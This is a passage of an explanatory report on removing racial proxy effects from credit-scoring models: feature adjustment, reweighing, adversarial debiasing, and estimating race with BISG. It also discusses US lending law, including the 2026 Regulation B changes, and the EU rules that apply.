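Subtracting an average is not enough for a numerical variable such as income. If incomes vary more in one group than in the other, very high and very low values will still reveal group membership. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, describe an earlier method that uses ranks instead. Someone whose income is higher than that of 70% of their own group receives the income found at that rank in a distribution common to all groups:

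altered income = F⁻¹(Fₐ(income))

Here Fₐ gives the person's rank within group a, and F⁻¹ turns a rank into an income from the common distribution.

Adjusting each variable separately can still leave combinations that reveal race. In the earlier example of two shops, neither variable would need altering on its own, yet the two together identify everyone's group. Johndrow and Lum therefore adjust the first variable for race, the second for race and the adjusted first variable, and so on. If this works, the whole set of inputs is independent of race, and so is any prediction based on it.

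Johndrow and Lum tested this on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, predicting who would be arrested again within two years. Models trained on the altered data gave nearly the same distribution of predictions for every race, and accuracy fell only slightly. They justify equal predictions by arguing that police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, so arrests overstate the difference in offending. Lenders would need a comparable argument about default. The prices that past lenders charged may have caused some of the gap in default rates, but a missed payment is a more direct measure of repayment than an arrest is of crime. The method also needs A for every new applicant.

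### The feature adjuster

Sharma proposes a way to alter a proxy without knowing the applicant's group. A "feature adjuster" learns a correction, g, from the applicant's other inputs, X, and adds it to the flagged variable:

adjusted Z = Z + g(X)

Training looks for the correction that minimizes

K² + λ × average of g(X)²

K, which the distributional proxy test measures, is the highest share of group members in any range of the adjusted variable. The second term penalizes large corrections so that the variable keeps some of its meaning, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A lender that cares more about hiding group membership would choose a small λ.

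An algorithm can't easily minimize the exact K, because the count in a range jumps whenever someone crosses its edge. Sharma spreads each person over nearby ranges, giving the closest the most weight, and replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

K ≈ τ × log Σ exp(pₖ / τ)

where pₖ is the group's share of range k and τ is a small number.

The adjuster uses A only in training. It can still make different corrections for different groups because the other inputs together carry information about A. If those inputs determined A exactly, the adjuster could subtract each group's average.

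#### Results against removal and unmodified use

Sharma first tested the adjuster on an artificial variable whose values rose with the probability of belonging to a group that made up 20% of the population. Of the twenty other variables, two were jointly related to group membership, four helped predict the outcome, and the rest were noise. Sharma built one adjuster from a neural network and another from decision trees. The table shows three versions of the variable the test had flagged, in the runs where it was a strong predictor. "Gain" is the improvement in AUC compared with dropping the variable.

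| Unmodified: highest group share | Unmodified: gain | Neural network: share | Neural network: gain | Trees: share | Trees: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.051 | 45% | 0.045 | 24% | 0.043 |
| 89% | 0.042 | 45% | 0.034 | 28% | 0.038 |
| 95% | 0.044 | 40% | 0.030 | 27% | 0.035 |

All the adjusted variables passed the test and kept between 68% and 90% of the gain. When the variable was a weak predictor, it kept between 39% and 137%, but these percentages mean little because the gains were tiny and each figure is the median of only three runs.

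The second experiment used the California income data in which low education revealed membership of the census category "some other race".

| Version of education | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| With random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted by neural network | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted by trees | 15.4% | 0.0077 |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0 |

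The adjusters did far better than random noise, which destroyed most of education's predictive value before it hid much about group membership. On Sharma's own measures, the adjusters are clearly better than removal.

#### What the lending model can reconstruct

These experiments measure how much the adjusted variable reveals by itself, but the lending model also has X as an input. The adjusted variable differs from the original only by g(X), so a model that can compute g(X) can undo the adjustment and recover Z. A linear regression recovers Z exactly if the correction is linear, because the weights on the other inputs shift to offset it. Every applicant then gets the same prediction as if the lender had left Z alone. Tree-based models would recover Z only roughly.

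A variable can therefore stop revealing A and still carry a spurious effect in combination with other inputs. Some of the accuracy the adjuster keeps may come from that effect. Sharma reports AUC and group shares, but not the variable's weight or the predictions for each group, so the results can't show how much.

The adjuster also works best when the other inputs predict A well, which is when a flexible lending model can infer A with the least help from Z. If X predicted A perfectly in case Z, the model's predictions for the four kinds of borrower could be 16%, 13%, 8% and 5%, the same as if the lender had included A as an input.

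Sharma relies on tests of disparate impact to deal with combinations of variables that reveal A. Spurious effects need a different check. A lender that trains an adjuster already has A, or an estimate of it, for past borrowers, so it could compare the finished model's predictions with those of an averaged model.

### Constraining the results

Other methods keep the inputs unchanged and aim to narrow the gap in results between groups. The usual measure is the approval-rate ratio, also called the adverse impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. In case Z, with a cut-off of 10%, the blind model's ratio is 40% / 80%, or 0.5.

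#### Reweighing

Reweighing gives some past borrowers more influence in training than others, so that default and group membership are unrelated in the weighted data. Each borrower's weight is

Pr(A) × Pr(Y) / Pr(A and Y)

for that borrower's own group and outcome. In case Z, a defaulter counts as 0.69 of a person in group 1 and as 1.82 people in group 0, which gives both groups a default rate of 10.2%. The lender then trains a blind model on the weighted records.

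That model would predict 11.9% with the shopping signal and 9.1% without it, a difference of 2.8 points, which is close to the signal's own effect of 3 points. In case P, the model would predict 10% for everyone, as the averaged model does. Reweighing works well in these examples because little or none of the gap in default rates comes from anything the lender should count.

#### Adversarial debiasing

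Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. One predicts default, while the other, the adversary, tries to guess the borrower's group from the first model's predictions. The first model minimizes

error in predicting default − λ × adversary's error in guessing A

so it does better when its predictions give the adversary nothing to work with. If it succeeds completely, predictions have the same distribution in both groups, and approval rates are equal at any cut-off. In case Z, a model with only the shopping signal could achieve this only by ignoring the signal, so it would lose the real 3 points as well.

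Some lenders use such methods. One engineer told Black and colleagues that a technique based on adversarial networks was "way more impactful" than dropping variables. Upstart told Relman Colfax that it had used adversarial debiasing to search for better models, but Relman Colfax did not check the details.

#### A lender in Southern Europe

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tested both methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Among borrowers, 15.2% defaulted within a year. The disadvantaged group was a "marginalized ethno-socioeconomic subgroup", and the models did not use sensitive attributes as inputs.

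| Model | AUC | Approval-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With reweighing | 1.1 points lower than without | 0.85 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

An AUC point here is 0.01. The more accurate of the two unconstrained models had the wider gap, and both remedies closed much of it with a modest loss of accuracy. Alcarva concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume, which is reasonable for this lender. In the FinRegLab tests, automated searches did better than reweighing, so the ranking of methods probably depends on the data.

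#### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also train many models and choose one that predicts almost as well as the original but has a smaller gap. Schmidt and Stephens (2019), in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Solutions to the Problems of Algorithmic Discrimination*, explain that with traditional models, lenders could only add or drop variables, for example by replacing one credit score with another. Machine-learning models have many more settings to vary. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) extends the search from versions of one type of model to different types, using mortgages as its example.

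Such searches often succeed because many different models can predict almost equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative therefore exists in nearly all cases. But a model can look fairer on the records used to choose it than it is with new applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer and Raghavan, 2024) argues that a purely numerical definition can't determine which models qualify, and that some standard of reasonable effort is needed.

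How much a search achieves depends on how much accuracy the lender will give up. Some firms in the interviews by Black and colleagues built thousands of models and accepted a 1% to 2% loss in performance. Others accepted no loss, and one interviewee said modelers would treat a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful.

Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, disagreed about how to measure the loss in performance. Relman Colfax would accept an alternative model if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. This is more precise because both models are tested on the same borrowers and their errors are largely correlated. But it can also detect differences too small to matter in practice, which was the monitor's concern.

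### Why equal outcomes are a different goal

A model can have a low approval-rate ratio without containing spurious effects. In the earlier example, half of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 are in financial trouble. People in trouble default at a rate of 20% and everyone else at 2%, whatever their group. If the lender can observe financial trouble directly and rejects applicants whose predicted default risk is above 10%, it approves 50% of group 1 and 75% of group 0. The ratio is 0.67, the same as for the logistic model in Southern Europe, even though the predicted risks are correct for both groups.

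Comparing only people who repay doesn't solve the problem. The Southern European logistic model approved good borrowers in the marginalized group 16.5 percentage points less often than other good borrowers. In the example, the gap is about 24 points, because many people in trouble still repay. The marginalized group in Alcarva's study is partly defined by socioeconomic position, so real differences in ability to repay may well explain some of its gap.

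The French financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination for a similar reason. It treats discrimination as a judgment that depends on norms and context, so a disparity alone can't establish it. Conversely, Relman Colfax pointed out in its first report on Upstart that a model can be reasonably accurate for every group and still have a disparate impact if a less discriminatory model would serve the lender equally well.

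Forcing the groups' outcomes closer together can even create a spurious effect. If the example includes the shopping signal, with its usual frequencies of 60% and 20% and no effect on default, a model with data on who is in trouble gives the signal no weight. Reweighing makes the groups' overall default rates equal, although group 1 has more people in trouble. Among people in trouble, the weighted data then show a lower default rate for group 1 than for group 0. A flexible blind model would predict a default rate of 17.7% for people in trouble who have the signal and 21.1% for those who don't, when the true rate is 20% for both.

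The two goals conflict most clearly when a spurious effect favors the disadvantaged group. In the reversed version of case Z, where group 1 is the safer group, the blind model's average predictions for the two groups differ by only about 0.1 points. Giving the signal its correct weight would widen the difference to 1.2 points, with group 1 at a disadvantage. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would therefore mean keeping the blind model and its spurious effect.

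## Auditing and correcting models under lending law

The most accurate ways to remove a spurious effect require data on each past borrower's race or sex, and American law restricts collecting and using that information. The main restrictions are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and covers consumer and business loans. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), it forbids lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless a law permits or requires it. A 2026 revision left that sentence unchanged.

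Outside mortgage lending, lenders generally may not ask about or record these attributes either, a ban that the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* kept in 2003. Mortgage lenders generally have to ask, because those covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act must collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, as CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* explains. A mortgage lender therefore has data on race that it may not use to judge applicants, while a credit card company usually has none.

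### Permitted uses

Mortgage lenders collect applicants' race and sex so that regulators and the public can monitor lending. A similar system is planned for small-business loans, but it has been scaled back. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued May 1, 2026 dropped interest rates and reasons for denial from the data lenders must report. Lenders have until January 1, 2028 to comply. Neither system records who later defaults, so the reports can reveal a gap in approvals but not a residual gap in default rates.

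Regulation B also lets lenders collect protected attributes for a self-test, a voluntary check of their own compliance. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the results are privileged, so regulators and applicants generally can't use them to prove a violation. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15* explains that if a test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes corrective action.

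The self-test privilege doesn't cover most audits of credit models. The Federal Reserve Board (1997) defined self-tests as methods that produce new information, such as sending fictitious applicants to a branch. It excluded reviews of existing loan files, with or without statistical analysis. A lender that estimates race from the names and addresses in its files is therefore probably not conducting a self-test, and a plaintiff might be able to use the findings in court.

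Lenders also can't use self-test data to judge applicants, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*. Suppose a lender asked past borrowers their race, fitted a model with and without it, and found that 3.3 of the 6.3 points it assigned to the shopping signal in case Z were spurious. The lender could drop the signal, but using the same data to build a corrected model for applicants would conflict with this limit.

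The last permitted use is a special purpose credit program, which offers loans to people whom ordinary lending serves badly. Such programs could once restrict eligibility by race or sex. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on April 22 and effective from July 21, forbids for-profit lenders to restrict eligibility by race, color, national origin or sex. To use another protected attribute, such as religion, they must show that each participant would otherwise have been denied credit because of it. Even the old rules let lenders consider race only when deciding who was eligible for a program, so they never clearly authorized using it to train a general credit model.

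### The end of the effects test

The 2026 rule also changes how federal regulators treat blind models. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended the "effects test", or disparate impact, to apply to credit.

The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no effects test. A neutral criterion is now illegal only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected attribute. In case Z, where a blind model can refuse group 1 three times as often as group 0, an applicant could have challenged the result directly under the old text. The applicant would now have to show that the lender chose or used the signal to help or harm a group.

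The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes but does not mention effects. The Fair Housing Act, by contrast, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and in 2015 the Supreme Court relied on that phrase when it allowed disparate impact claims. The CFPB says that earlier regulators found the effects test only in congressional committee reports. One, a Senate report on the 1976 version of the credit law, said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

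Opponents can reasonably reply that in the same 2015 case, the Supreme Court also allowed disparate impact claims under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans, which has no wording about effects either. The CFPB answers that this part contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without disparate impact liability, and that the credit statute has no comparable exemption. Judges will have to decide, since the Supreme Court has ruled that courts, not agencies, have the last word on what a statute means. Past decisions give them little guidance. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts had accepted such claims under the credit statute with little analysis, and two had assumed without deciding that they were valid.

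#### Lawsuits and state law

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their suit challenges the rule's removal of disparate impact, its limits on special purpose programs and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. In early December 2026, the CFPB's online commentary still contained the new text.

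Lenders still have to consider disparate impact while they wait for the courts. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and other loans secured by a home, although in January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on disparate impact. State law may cover other loans. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. NCLC, the National Consumer Law Center, represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts suit, but New York's financial regulator has also written to lenders to remind them that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Massachusetts had already used its own authority in the Earnest settlement over college default rates.

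To avoid liability in some states, a national lender therefore needs to know how its model affects each group, but its federal regulator discourages decisions based on that knowledge. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to test their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the guidance required would be too detailed for a regulation.

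### Whether the adjusted model is lawful

Regulation B was written for scorecards and loan officers and does not mention models that use race only in training, so whether it permits them depends on what it means to "consider" race.

Opponents of using race to train credit models can draw several arguments from the text. Official commentary on credit scoring, which the 2026 rule kept, says that besides age, "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." The ban on considering race also covers every aspect of a credit transaction, and the CFPB lists among those aspects "standards of creditworthiness," which modern lenders set by training models. The CFPB has also complained that disparate impact liability may lead lenders to consider protected attributes when they develop policies, as a lender does when it trains a model with race. The CFPB calls such consideration contrary to the statute's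 purposes.

On the other side, the lender's formula need not include race. In case Z, the averaged model predicts a default rate of 9 + 3Z percent and the blind model predicts 7.7 + 6.3Z percent. Both formulas contain only the shopping signal, so changing an applicant's race changes neither prediction. Unlike the blind model, the averaged model does not use the signal as a proxy for the applicant's group, which arguably serves the purpose of the ban better. Lenders that search for less discriminatory models already use estimates of race to choose between formulas, so training with race extends an existing practice. However, the CFPB's objection could apply to those searches too, which would weaken this last argument.

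Yang and Dobbie use race to train their algorithms and argue that this upholds the principle behind the Equal Protection Clause, which requires governments to treat people equally. Many lawyers read the clause as forbidding any algorithm that uses race. Yang and Dobbie argue that this reading doesn't ensure equal treatment, because an algorithm that ignores race can still treat people differently by race through the weights on other inputs. They use race in training to prevent this.

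Yang and Dobbie's argument is persuasive about what a race-blind model does, but it helps private lenders only indirectly, because they must follow the credit statutes and the Equal Protection Clause binds only governments. Yang and Dobbie wrote before the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, which the CFPB cites when it warns about balancing outcomes by race.

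A plaintiff would be easy to find. In case Z, the adjustment raises the predicted risk from 7.7% to 9% for people without the signal, two thirds of whom belong to group 0. One of those group 0 members, whose actual risk is 5%, could say that the lender raised their interest rate because of statistics about race. The lender could answer that it applied the same formula to everyone, but it would have to admit that it used race to find the formula. Training only on white borrowers, as in the "minorities-as-whites" version, would be even harder to defend, because the lender would be discarding other people's records based on their race.

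The adjusted model carries a serious legal risk for race and sex, even though the arguments in its favor are reasonable. But Regulation B already lets scoring systems include age if they don't count it against older applicants. A lender could train the model with age included, correct the weights on variables such as email provider, and then give all applicants the same number of points for age. This is probably the safest way for an American lender to try the method.

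### Estimating race from names and addresses

Lenders and regulators that don't know borrowers' race usually estimate it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed and financial regulators adopted. It starts with the racial makeup of people who have a given surname, and then adjusts for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, which in this notation is

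Pr(a | s, g) = Pr(a | s) × Pr(g | a) / Σ Pr(a′ | s) × Pr(g | a′)

Here s is the surname, g is the area, and the sum runs over all groups a′. Pr(a | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group a, and Pr(g | a) is the share of all members of group a who live in that area. Both come from census data.

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 4 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is

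(0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 73%

If the two population figures were reversed, the probability would be 14%. The same surname can therefore lead to opposite guesses in different neighborhoods.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Relatives often live near each other, so this isn't quite true. A newer version adds first names, which usually improves the guesses but requires a similar assumption.

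Regulators used BISG to support a 2013 case that cost the auto lender Ally $98 million. Critics objected that the method exaggerated the racial gap in what borrowers paid.

#### Why estimates can exaggerate or hide a gap

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explained how such errors arise. An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. The first is to apply a threshold, so that everyone whose probability of belonging to a group exceeds, say, 50% counts as a member. The second is to count each person partly in each group. With pᵢ for person i's probability of belonging to a group, and Dᵢ equal to 1 if the lender approved them and 0 if not, the weighted approval rate for the group is

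Σ pᵢDᵢ / Σ pᵢ

In a hypothetical example, a rich and a poor neighborhood have 100 applicants each. Group 0 makes up 70% of the rich neighborhood and 30% of the poor one, and the rest belong to group 1. The auditor knows only where people live, so the threshold method assigns everyone in the rich neighborhood to group 0 and everyone in the poor one to group 1. The table shows the gap in approval rates under three lending policies. Chen and colleagues use the first two to show how the threshold method exaggerates the gap.

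| Lending policy | True gap | Threshold estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the rich neighborhood, refuses the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Approves 70% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 in the rich neighborhood, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Approves 80% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 in the rich neighborhood, 30% and 20% in the poor one | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

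The threshold method exaggerates the gap in every case because its mistakes are correlated with approvals. Group 1 members who live in the rich neighborhood are likely to get a loan, but the auditor counts them in group 0.

The weighted method works perfectly under the first policy, where neighbors of different races have the same chance of approval. It fails when the lender treats neighbors differently. Chen and colleagues showed that its error in a group's approval rate is

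−(average covariance, within areas, between membership and approval) / (group's share of applicants)

Under the third policy, the lender favors group 0 over group 1 within each neighborhood. The weighted method misses this within-neighborhood difference, which is the part of the gap that looks most like direct discrimination, and so understates the gap by more than a quarter.

Chen and colleagues inferred race from location alone in real mortgage applications. They found that the threshold method generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while the weighted method tended to understate it. An auditor who reports both estimates can give a better sense of the uncertainty, but the true gap may lie outside the range between them, as the second policy shows.

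Auditors can instead report every gap consistent with the data. Xin and colleagues report that Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) proved that estimates of race generally can't determine a disparity exactly, and worked out how to calculate the tightest possible bounds. The second policy illustrates the problem. The auditor can see that the lender approved 73 people in the rich neighborhood and 27 in the poor one, but not which group each person belongs to. Group 0 would be ahead by 94 points if as many of those approved as possible belonged to it, while group 1 would be ahead by 14 points if as many as possible belonged to group 1. This range includes the true gap of 10 points, but is too wide to show which group is ahead. Adding surnames would narrow it, but it would shrink to a single number only if surname and neighborhood together identified everyone's race.

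#### Mixed groups in North Carolina

Many audits use regression to compare people with similar finances, and estimated race causes a further problem there. Xin and colleagues showed that the effect the regression finds for a group is a mixture of the true effects of all the groups. In the simplest case,

estimated effect for label j = Σ (share of people labeled j who belong to group k) × (true effect for group k)

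where the sum runs over all groups k. If many people labeled Black are really white, the estimate for Black people moves toward the one for white people.

The researchers tested this with the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their race when they registered. They matched each voter to the average car insurance price for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. They then estimated each voter's race from first name, surname and zip code, and assigned the most likely label.

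The method identified only 65% of the Black voters and labeled 32% of them white. Xin and colleagues describe its accuracy as relatively high, but their figure of 74% is the share of people labeled Black who had reported being Black, so it leaves out the Black voters the method missed.

The table shows how much more each group paid than white voters, in dollars a month. "Mixing alone" is the gap the regression would show if the only problem were that the labels combine people from different groups. The controls are age, sex, and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment.

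| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Estimated race | Reported race, with controls | Estimated race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

For Black voters, mixing alone would cut the gap from $2.66 to $1.71, because the group labeled Black includes many white voters and the group labeled white includes many Black voters. The average for the group labeled Black falls to $2.08 above the true white level, while the average for the group labeled white rises to $0.37 above it.

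Yet the estimate from the actual prices was $3.42, well above the true value. The method is more likely to label someone Black if they live in a mostly Black zip code, and those zip codes had higher prices for everyone. It was also more likely to label Black voters white if they lived in cheaper, mostly white areas. This second error outweighed the first, and controlling for local income and poverty didn't remove it.

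The size of the second error may not carry over to lending. In these data, prices differed only by zip code, age and sex, so race could affect prices only through them, and zip code was also one of the inputs used to estimate race. A lender's decisions also depend on individual credit files. The direction of the error is hard to predict too. Xin and colleagues cite some mortgage studies in which using estimated race exaggerated gaps and others in which it reduced them.

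#### What the errors do to a correction

Errors in estimated race also weaken the tests and corrections for hidden confounding. Suppose a lender in case Z estimates group membership correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to shopping or default. The signal's true effect is 3 points, but the blind model gives it a weight of 6.3. A regression that includes the estimated group lowers the weight to 5.3, which removes only about a third of the spurious part.

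Most of the error remains because the estimated group doesn't explain all of the real difference between groups, and the signal still helps to predict the rest. A coefficient-shift test would have the same flaw. The signal's weight would fall by only 1.1 points, so an auditor might conclude that confounding was minor. A small shift measured with estimated race is therefore weak evidence that a variable is safe. Errors that depend on neighborhood, like those in North Carolina, could make the result worse or better, especially for variables, such as postcodes, that are used to estimate race.

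### How compliance teams work within these limits

The interviews by Black and colleagues and those that Sharma cites suggest that compliance teams mostly use correlation lists to review variables and drop-one analysis to review finished models. Both methods fit the legal restrictions fairly well because they use estimated race in testing but not in the model's formula.

Neither method measures a spurious effect. A correlation list leaves out the residual gap in default rates, and drop-one analysis measures a variable's contribution to unequal outcomes, whatever the reason for it. In case Z, removing the shopping signal would eliminate the 40-point gap in approvals even if none of the signal's weight were spurious. A compliance team could measure the spurious part by adding estimated race to a model of past defaults, although errors in the race estimates would make that part look smaller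 than it is.

Teams also lack agreed thresholds for how much correlation with race to accept and how much accuracy to give up. The 2026 rule makes federal guidance on either less likely, because the CFPB no longer recognizes the liability that many of these reviews were meant to prevent.

### The European approach

The European Union relies more on limiting the data that lenders may use. Its 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has applied since November 20, 2026, through member states' national laws. Lenders must assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. They may not use data from social networks or the "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health.

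Bank records of income and spending fit this description easily. An applicant's type of phone or the time of day they apply would be harder to justify, however well it predicts default, because it gives little information about their finances. So the directive would exclude some of the data most exposed to confounding without requiring anyone to measure the spurious part. But it would not solve the problem for bank transactions, which can contain the same shopping signal.

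The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers more room than American law does to use sensitive data to correct models. It classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers may process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

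Using ethnicity data to train an adjusted model could plausibly count as correcting bias under the Act. It also seems compatible with the directive, because the lender would not use the applicant's own ethnicity to assess them. Sex and age are not special categories, so general data-protection and equality law governs their use. Even if the law permits using ethnicity data, a European lender that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity would have to ask them or estimate it, with the same kinds of error as in American audits.
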